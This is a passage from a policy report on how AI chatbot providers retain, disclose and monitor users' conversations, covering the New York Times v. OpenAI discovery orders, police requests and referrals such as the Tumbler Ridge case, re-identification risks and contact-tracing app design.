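A chatbot provider's usage logs contain what its customers typed, which may include a diagnosis, a password or a plan to leave a spouse, whereas compute records show who is using AI chips and how heavily. Providers keep these logs to show people their past chats, fix faults, improve their models and investigate misuse. In the best-documented case of reuse, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of its users' conversations as evidence in a copyright suit against the company.

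### One prompt through OpenAI's systems

Suppose a woman with a free ChatGPT account asks whether she should worry about a lump in her breast. Her question can leave several records:

1. OpenAI's server receives the text in readable form and saves the question and answer in her chat history, where they stay until she deletes them.
2. The company also logs the exchange. According to a court filing by the publishers suing OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026), it keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage.
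3. A misuse detector may check the conversation. If it raises a flag, a reviewer may read the chat and the company may keep it for longer.
4. Unless she has opted out, OpenAI may use the chat to train its models. Staff may also copy it into a collection for testing.

If a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their account at once and from the company's systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), unless the company must keep it for legal or security reasons. OpenAI's help pages also make an exception for chats that the company has already de-identified (stripped of names and similar details) and separated from the account.

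Anthropic and Google had different rules for their consumer chatbots. These were the main terms in late 2025:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Up to five years if the user allows training on them | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| After the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Removed, except for copies already chosen for human review |
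| Flagged or reviewed chats | Longer, where security requires it | Up to two years, and the detector's scores for up to seven | Up to three years, detached from the account |

Until August 2025, Anthropic generally deleted consumer chats from its internal systems within 30 days. It then asked users whether it could train on their chats and keep them for five years. The change shows how quickly a provider can enlarge its own data store, though it was not function creep, because Anthropic announced it and gave users a choice.

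Some business customers can avoid most of this storage. Under OpenAI's zero-retention agreements, the company doesn't log what a customer's software sends to its models or what the models return. The agreements don't cover people who use ChatGPT directly, and some features don't work without storage. Even with zero retention, in 2025 OpenAI kept images that its scanner flagged as possible child abuse, and Anthropic kept the results of its misuse detectors. A business that buys zero retention may also log its customers' chats on its own servers, and a court could order it to hand them over.

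### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. Other news publishers brought similar suits. They argue, among other things, that ChatGPT "regurgitates" their work, meaning it repeats it nearly word for word, and the evidence for that would be in users' conversations.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting such evidence. On 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most software connected to OpenAI's models. It overrode the choices of users who had deleted their chats or opened a "temporary" one, though they had no part in the lawsuit.

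OpenAI appealed, calling the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. It said it would hold the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it said it was still storing some data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted that month were still within the 30-day period when the order arrived.

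OpenAI and the publishers disagree about whether the company fully obeyed the order. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the order and that its own witness admitted this. OpenAI rejects their account, and told its users in 2025 that it was taking steps to comply. In February 2026 Judge Wang referred to "an ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

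Zero-retention agreements held up against the preservation order because OpenAI had no logs from those customers to keep. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were exempt only because the court clarified two weeks later that the order excluded them. Another judge could decide differently about stored data, but it is much harder to demand logs that were never kept.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They first sought 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). They later asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant. The publishers refused, and in November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce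 all 20 million.

OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter to the judge:

- Almost all the conversations were irrelevant. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% contained relevant material, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.
- A search for strings of words shared with the publishers' articles could find those conversations without exposing the rest.
- De-identification was not designed to remove information that is private but doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code.
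- No court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant emails, even under a confidentiality order.
- The Times had resisted producing 82,150 of its own staff's AI logs, citing the same kinds of private information.

In a reply letter, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence. They also cited a suit by music publishers in which Anthropic had offered 5 million prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI said Judge Wang's order rested on that example alone. If so, one company's concession helped justify a larger demand on another, much as BT's child abuse filter helped film studios win their first blocking order.

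According to the National Law Review, Judge Wang found that three protections addressed the privacy problem: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a standing protective order limited how the parties could use it. OpenAI said the order allowed only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants to access the sample.

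District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about whether parties to a civil suit could obtain recordings from police wiretaps. In passages that the publishers quote, Judge Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

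Judge Stein's first reason gives providers a strong incentive to keep less data. People can't use a chatbot without disclosing their words to the company that runs it, but the company decides how long to store them. Under his reasoning, storing conversations in the ordinary course of business weakens users' claim to privacy, and it also creates records that others can demand.

OpenAI's best argument was that a search would have exposed far fewer people. But a search for matching words can miss a close paraphrase, and the publishers would have had to trust the company they were suing to run it. Judge Wang also thought conversations without copied text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence. OpenAI later relied on how few of the 20 million conversations contained copied text.

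The protections also differ in strength. Cutting the demand from 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million spared about 98.6% of them, but did not protect the people whose conversations were in the sample. The protective order forbids lawyers to misuse the logs, but it can't stop someone from stealing their copy. Only de-identification would still protect people if the logs were stolen.

### Redactions, more logs and a request for sanctions

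OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. It had used an AI tool to remove private details, then added further layers of redaction. Judge Wang called the result "unusable". On 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, OpenAI supplied a less redacted version. The publishers complain that this version still hid many of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

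In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in collections of 78 million and 10 million. The order, quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required the parties to agree on how to de-identify them. These conversations predate OpenAI's filter against regurgitation, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports, so they might show more copying than later ones.

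The publishers say OpenAI had assembled the larger collection by June 2023 for an internal project called Giraffe, which tested how often its models repeated copyrighted text. A user who deleted a chat later that year may have been unable to delete the copy in this collection. The project's purpose was reasonable, but it created another store of data that a court could demand. By the publishers' account, OpenAI opposed handing over the collection for months, then said in May 2026 that it had been on a computer they could inspect since April 2025. If that is right, OpenAI had lost track of who could access 78 million conversations.

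In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of falsely claiming that it couldn't search its logs and of distorting the sample. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the judge to bar the company from relying on the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

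OpenAI has made the sample part of its defence. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, OpenAI asks the court to decide the case without a trial. Its expert found 24 instances of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages the memorandum mentions were 29 and 43 words long. The publishers say the substitutions left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched their articles from the web, so the true rate of copying may be higher.

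The court has therefore openly used records that their owners never expected strangers to read, and both sides have found them useful. This is repurposing as this report uses the term, but it was done through a public ruling that OpenAI could challenge. Users could not easily challenge it, since most would never learn whether the sample included their conversations.

### Warrants and other official requests

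Police and other government agencies usually ask about particular people. OpenAI divides their requests into three kinds: non-content requests, for details such as a user's name and payment records; content requests, for the conversations themselves, usually with a search warrant; and emergency requests, which concern a danger of death or serious injury. The figures come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports and, for 2026, from its *Trust & transparency* page.

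| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold in 18 months. The number is still tiny for a company with more than a billion users, but each request can uncover years of someone's conversations. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and to only one of the ten emergency requests. The published figures don't show how often OpenAI refused, because they don't separate refusals from requests for which it had no data.

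The publishers' civil case against OpenAI probably reached far more conversations than all these government requests combined. A warrant normally requires a judge to find probable cause linking an account to a crime, whereas the publishers needed to show only that the logs were relevant to their suit and that the burden of producing them was proportionate. However, the police learn whose chats they are reading, while the publishers' lawyers are not supposed to.

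In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security agents in Maine were looking for the administrator of child abuse websites. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts, so the agents asked OpenAI who had typed them. OpenAI had already received similar demands, and had disclosed data for ten content requests in the second half of 2024.

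Police can also get chats without asking the provider. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, FBI agents seized devices containing documents that the defendant had prepared with Claude about his legal position. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. Chats taken from seized devices don't appear in any AI company's transparency report.

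Anthropic says it challenges requests for user data that are too broad or legally deficient, and tells the users concerned unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. OpenAI (2026) says it requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger before disclosing user data. Both companies may also report a user to the police without being asked.

Private litigants, such as a spouse in a divorce or a former employer, can serve subpoenas too. OpenAI's procedure for these subpoenas, published in April 2026, is to notify users before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate (OpenAI, 2026). Notice lets a user object in court, which the target of a wiretap can't do until the tap is over. US law generally bars email companies from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, but whether that protection extends to chatbots is unsettled.

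### Identifying people by what they describe

De-identification software removes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, but it will miss some. If it left a name in one conversation out of 1,000, a sample of 20 million conversations would contain 20,000 with names in them.

Even perfect removal leaves a harder problem, because ordinary facts can identify someone in combination. Suppose a user mentions that she lives in a certain town of 50,000 people. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 100 grew up in Portugal, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of residents with all three is:

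50,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.1

A person who fits these facts is therefore very likely to be the only one who does. A colleague who knows the facts could recognise her and then read whatever else she told the chatbot. Long conversations contain many such facts, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI has said its logs often exceed 5,000 words.

According to Forbes, investigators did not need OpenAI's data to identify the suspect in the Maine case, because he had told the undercover agent about his years in Germany, his father's military service and his health checks.

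Researchers and journalists have tested the problem on several kinds of data:

- In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from searches about her town, her relatives' surname and her dog.
- Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight film ratings with approximate dates, two of them possibly wrong, were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in a data set that Netflix had released without names.
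- Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users in 2023 and asked it to guess facts such as their location, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time.
- In January 2026 Tianshi Li used AI models with web search on interviews that Anthropic had conducted by chatbot and published without names. They linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published research.

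These percentages don't apply directly to the 20 million ChatGPT conversations. AOL gave each user a number that linked their searches, whereas a random sample of separate conversations gives a snooper less to combine. The Netflix result shows that a record is unique, but a snooper would still need outside information to name its owner. Staab's team tested how well people's characteristics could be guessed, not their identities. Li's test comes closest, but scientists who discuss their published work are unusually easy to identify. Nobody has publicly reported identifying a ChatGPT user from the court's sample.

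Still, trying to identify people from de-identified chats now takes less work. The reporters who found Thelma Arnold had to follow up clues by hand, while an AI agent can read thousands of conversations and search the web for each one. Removing more detail makes this harder, but OpenAI's first attempt removed so much that the logs were useless as evidence. Courts would do better to treat de-identified chats as private records, with tight limits on who can open them and a date for destroying them.

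### How long to keep the logs

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data or keep it for longer than it needed. Deletion is the surest protection against a later demand for chat logs. But a company that deletes everything immediately can't tell whether a user who asks about a poison today spent last month asking how to avoid a post-mortem. It also can't check a complaint that its chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, or review old chats when it discovers a new kind of misuse.

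Keeping flagged chats for longer than the rest is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day and flags one in 1,000. If it keeps everything for five years, it will hold about 1.8 billion conversations. If it keeps ordinary chats for 30 days and flagged ones for two years, it will hold about 31 million, and investigators can still look back over the month before a flag. They would lose the early stages of a plan spread over six months, and any chats more than 30 days old that the detector missed. The provider would also store innocent people's wrongly flagged chats about 24 times as long as ordinary ones.

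OpenAI has said it is working on encryption that would make ordinary chats unreadable even to its own staff, while automated systems would look for serious misuse. Until such encryption exists, what a court or a thief can obtain depends largely on how long the provider keeps its logs. A provider has to set that period before it expects a lawsuit, because after that a court can punish it for deleting relevant logs.

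## AI misuse detection and reports to the police

In a referral, an AI company finds a worrying conversation and reports the user to the police without being ordered to. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. In the six months before that, it received 146 official requests for the content of conversations, so the police may now learn about more ChatGPT users from OpenAI's own reports than from warrants.

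### From an automated flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation about violence can reach the police:

1. Software scans what users write and how their accounts behave. It includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), AI models that reason about a conversation, and lists of known forbidden files.
2. When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged text, the conversation around it and any relevant history.
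3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, acts against the account or escalates the case. For a serious breach, OpenAI bans the user and tries to stop them from opening new accounts. The user can appeal, but only to OpenAI.
4. Investigators look harder at the escalated cases and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

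OpenAI sets the threshold at every step, deciding how sensitive the software is, what the usage policy forbids, which cases deserve an investigation and what counts as imminent. A judge normally has to find probable cause before agents can listen to a wiretap. By the time OpenAI refers a case to the police, software has searched the conversation and at least one employee has read it, but a judge may not see the case until officers want a warrant or have arrested someone.

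The software's threshold is the hardest for outsiders to check. It also limits every later step, because reviewers don't normally see conversations the software didn't flag.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced measures that stop short of calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account over violence.

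### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager. Reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her to the police. The company's vice president of global policy later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold (O’Leary, 2026). Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed.

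Police say she killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the earlier ban widely known on 21 February. OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary sent her letter, which described looser criteria for referrals. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. She promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated system. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

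OpenAI had probably begun to loosen the criteria before the killings, since O'Leary dated the work on them with outside experts to "several months ago". In her letter, she doesn't mention any review of the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. If nobody did one, the new criteria could help only with people whom the software flagged afterwards. Such a review would also have needed the old chats, so deleting logs early can prevent one.

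OpenAI hasn't published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether the June decision was reasonable. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general asked for the conversations and the company refused. The province sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders rejected the advice. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the outcome depended more on the executives who applied the threshold than on how it was worded.

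The province also argues that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but officers would have received a report about a teenager eight months before the attack, perhaps with no target or date. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, saying the case belonged in British Columbia because it involved the local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This argument about where to hold the trial is convenient for the company, but it is also a fair reminder that a referral helps only if someone acts on it well.

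### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI published its first quarterly figure for law enforcement referrals on 30 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't name the countries or agencies that received the reports, give an earlier quarter for comparison or count the arrests that followed. OpenAI did say that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

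In the other story, which Rijo summarises, the authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT a plan to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. Since his release on 13 August, he has had to wear a court-ordered bracelet and has been banned from approaching his son. These dates put his arrest around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 or so that OpenAI made from July onwards.

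His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because the replies might show that he was using ChatGPT to make up a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him, and a court can't weigh either possibility without them.

Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told the company's chatbot, Claude, that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. Florida prosecutors can charge a written threat as a second-degree felony. The sheriff said the woman admitted using Claude like a "diary".

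Her case raises the question of whether a chat with Claude falls under Florida's law, which covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. A paper diary in a drawer wouldn't normally qualify. If a chat with Claude does, it may be partly because Anthropic's staff can read it, in which case the monitoring helps create the offence it detects.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews reports and passes them to the police. That is roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of OpenAI's police referrals, although several reports can concern the same user. US law requires companies to report such material when they learn of it. Reviewers can usually tell what an image shows, but when they read a violent conversation they have to predict what the user will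 do.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans. Even those figures wouldn't show how often the police found a real plot rather than a harmless person, and without that information nobody can say whether 200 referrals a quarter is too many or too few.

### The duty to report

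Canada has come under more pressure than most countries to make referrals compulsory, but its main bill, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), doesn't do so. The bill covers large chatbots as well as social media. It was still in committee on 5 December 2026, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

Under the bill's chatbot provisions, in the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a company would have to give a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for telling the police about users who might kill or seriously injure someone. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Companies would also have to report how many times they had notified the police, which agencies they had told and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances.

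Another provision would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm themselves or someone else, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they could reach a human being. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that this service might be the RCMP. The text is less alarming than that, because it requires the company to direct the user to the service, not to send the conversation there. The next section creates more uncertainty because it lets the government add measures for these situations by regulation. The government might use it to impose a reporting duty without another vote in Parliament. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, adds that the regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

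Publishing the number of reports made to the police could by itself also push companies to report more. After an attack, a company whose published count was three would face harder questions than one whose count was 3,000.

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether private conversations with a chatbot count as hosting.

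California's AB 1988 would require human review of some companion chatbot conversations. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, if a user expressed an intent to harm themselves or others twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a moderator had read the messages in context. The moderator would then follow the company's own policy. The bill was in state Senate committees when Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* described it.

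The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, argues against focusing on mandatory reports because they would require companies to search and disclose private conversations on a huge scale, and would take effect only when harm is already close. It favours regulating how companies design chatbots and assess their risks. That might prevent more harm overall, but a safer chatbot wouldn't necessarily stop someone who had already decided to attack a school.

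### A rare crime among a billion users

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false positives when the behavior it detects is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence, and the detector flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 planners and about 1 million other people, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

Human review greatly changes the numbers. Suppose reviewers, and then investigators, each recognise 90% of the real planners they see and wrongly pass on 1% of the others.

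| Stage | Planners remaining | Other people remaining | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| First human review | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Investigation | 729 | about 100 | 88% |

If the company called the police after the first review, it would report about 10,000 people who were planning nothing. An investigation cuts that to about 100. But each stage also misses some of the 1,000 people who are planning something, and by the end the company has missed 271 of them.

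The last row is probably too optimistic. It assumes that investigators' mistakes are independent of reviewers' mistakes, but the people reviewers wrongly flag tend to be the hardest to judge, such as a novelist writing in the first person or a man who describes revenge on his boss but will never take it. If investigators wrongly refer 10% of these people to the police instead of 1%, the company reports about 1,000 of them, and only 42% of its referrals are correct.

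Review is also expensive and intrusive. At five minutes each, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours to review, or a year's work for some 46 people. Strangers would read the private conversations of a million users who had planned nothing harmful, and the company might then keep those chats longer because the software had flagged them.

Companies under pressure after an attack may want more sensitive software. Suppose the new version catches 95% of the planners but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would find 50 more planners and wrongly flag 4 million more people. The change might still be worth making, but the reviewers would have five times as much to read and would probably read it less carefully.

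These numbers are invented, but alarming conversations are common. Platformer cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users express suicidal intent. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them presumably don't threaten anyone else, but a violence detector has to tell them apart from the tiny number of people who do.

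### When a referral is worth making

One reason to refer a user to the police is that the company may be the only one who knows about the threat. Banning the user doesn't remove the danger, and a ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. Many people would also find it indefensible for a company to read a credible plan for murder, close the account and tell nobody.

How sure the company should be depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the user is really planning an attack, *s* the chance that a report enables the police to stop it, *B* the benefit of stopping it and *H* the harm of reporting an innocent person. A referral does more good than harm if

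*p* × *s* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If stopping an attack does 100 times as much good as a false report does harm, and the police stop half of the real plots they hear about, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 2% chance of planning an attack. In the worked example, the chance is far below 2% after the automated flag alone, but above it after the first human review.

However, *s* depends on how many reports the police receive. If 10,000 groundless reports left officers able to stop only one real plot in ten, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and cases that had passed only the first review would no longer meet it. People who agree on how much a life is worth may therefore still disagree about referrals because they differ over how well the police would handle the reports.

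A false report may bring armed officers to the home of someone who is mentally ill, or lead to weeks in custody before anyone has proved anything. The company's staff also have less information than other people who must decide whether to report someone, such as therapists. In 1976 California's highest court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, and many places now have similar rules. But a therapist has met the patient, can ask what they meant and will usually have explained the limits of confidentiality at the start. A company reviewer has only the text, and users may not know that anyone reads their conversations.

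Fear of a report might also stop people from talking about violent thoughts or seeking help. This worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. If fear stopped 1% of the 1.2 million people who express suicidal intent each week from doing so, that would be 12,000 people. Whether they would be worse off is disputed, since Gizmodo notes several reports of people who harmed themselves or others after using chatbots. OpenAI handles most suicidal conversations by pointing users to helplines and to people they trust. Keeping those cases away from the police should make users less afraid to talk, provided they know about the policy.

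Milder responses need less certainty. Showing a helpline number to a million people who don't need it annoys them only briefly, so an automated flag may be enough. Ending a chat or pausing an account is more intrusive but easy to reverse. A police report is very hard to take back, so it should come only after a close investigation, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### Propagandists, rivals and banned countries

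AI companies also use the same kinds of detection for purposes largely unrelated to saving lives. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began publishing such cases in February 2024, including an apparent organised crime group in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described banning a group of accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. The investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and went on to examine a website, copied academic papers and an index that favoured Russia. This is closer to intelligence work than to content moderation, although OpenAI does it openly.

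AI companies also use misuse detection to protect their business, by catching rivals who copy their models through *distillation*. The rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and in early 2025 the company said it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done so.

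A single question from someone copying the model may look like a student's homework, so the company has to compare many accounts and look for shared payment details, similar wording or methodical progress from one subject to the next. A university testing the model or a business processing a million documents can show similar patterns. The software needed to link accounts and compare customers' questions could just as easily find everyone who asks about a certain strike or politician.

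Bans by country create a similar need to work out where users are. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned from unsupported countries. A user in Shanghai can hide their location with a VPN and borrow a foreign phone number. Either company could then look for clues such as the language of the conversations, the hours of use or mentions of local places, but many of these would also fit a Chinese student in Toronto.

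None of this is necessarily repurposing. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so there is a safety argument for catching copiers, and a company that tells customers it enforces rules against copying is acting within its mandate. A company would be repurposing its monitoring if it justified keeping conversations longer, or letting staff read them, by saying lives were at risk, and then used those conversations to learn what a competitor was building. There is no public evidence that any AI company has done this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect because the same teams and tools may look for both threats to life and copying.

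### Governments that want referrals

OpenAI's investigations have sometimes helped the targets of repression. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. OpenAI took the status reports as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, and published its findings. But a company can also use this kind of monitoring to identify dissidents from their chats.

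A repressive government could use the existing referral system against protesters. It could ask the company, as Canada did, to refer people who plan violence, and then count an unauthorised demonstration as violence. The company could refuse, but refusing is harder if the government can threaten its staff or customers in the country. Even a refusal might not keep the information from the government, because the company doesn't fully control where a referral ends up. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI reported to the FBI, and the FBI chose to forward the information.

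There is no well-documented case of a government using AI referrals against its critics, but BT's experience with Cleanfeed, its child abuse filter, makes the danger plausible. The bans on use in China offer some protection, because a company that does no business there has less to lose by refusing the Chinese police. But enforcing those bans creates another risk, because a list of accounts that evade them would include people who may also be evading their own government's internet controls.

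## Technical designs that limit capture and reuse

Nobody can hand over a record that doesn't exist. In 2020, governments had to decide how their Covid contact-tracing apps would record whom an infected person had met. Singapore's app let the health ministry identify those contacts, while Apple and Google's system kept the information on people's phones. The two did roughly the same job during the same pandemic, so comparing them is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether design can prevent reuse. The comparison is rough because the countries also had different laws and police.

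### Singapore's TraceTogether

In *TraceTogether Programme* (Balakrishnan, 2020), an answer to parliament, the minister in charge described how the app worked:

1. A user registered a mobile number and, after an upgrade, a national identity number.
2. The phone used Bluetooth to detect other users nearby. It kept an encrypted record of each encounter for 25 days.
3. If the user tested positive, these records went to the Ministry of Health.
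4. A small group of officials used them to find the contacts and quarantine those at risk.

TraceTogether's registration details tied each encounter to a person. If a user deregistered, the government deleted those details from its server, after which nobody could decrypt the data that user's phone had exchanged with others, according to Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021).

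Singapore's minister Vivian Balakrishnan told parliament on 5 June 2020 that TraceTogether data "is only used for contact tracing". The police had already asked for some of it in May for a murder investigation, according to Techgoondu's *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (2021). They could ask because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets them obtain any data for a criminal investigation, and the app was not exempt. The government disclosed this power in January 2021, in Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021). Malay Mail (2021) reported Balakrishnan as saying he had been so enamoured of the technology that he "got blindsided".

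The police gained nothing from their request for TraceTogether data because the suspect's phone didn't have the app, as Tan (2021) explained in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*. Parliament then limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. By April 2022 the police had not requested it again, according to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022).

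The promise failed the first time the police requested the records, because the government could decrypt them and the police had the power to demand them. That one request yielded nothing useful and did little harm.

### The Apple and Google system

Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes a different path for the data:

1. Each phone broadcasts a random number that changes every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the numbers it receives from other phones.
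2. If a user tests positive and consents, the phone uploads the keys to the numbers it has recently broadcast. It doesn't upload the numbers it received.
3. Every other phone downloads the list of keys at least once a day and compares it with its own stored numbers.
4. If there is a match, the phone can warn its owner. The health authority learns the day, length and signal strength of the contact, but not who was involved.

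A police officer with a court order for the server would get a list of random numbers from infected people's phones, but no record of whom they had met. The officer could still seize a suspect's phone. *Privacy versus Public Health* (White and van Basshuysen, 2021) cites a cryptographer's example in which a Bluetooth sensor records a phone's random number during a burglary, and police then check suspects' phones for a match. Police would have to check each phone separately, whereas a central database can reveal many people's contacts at once.

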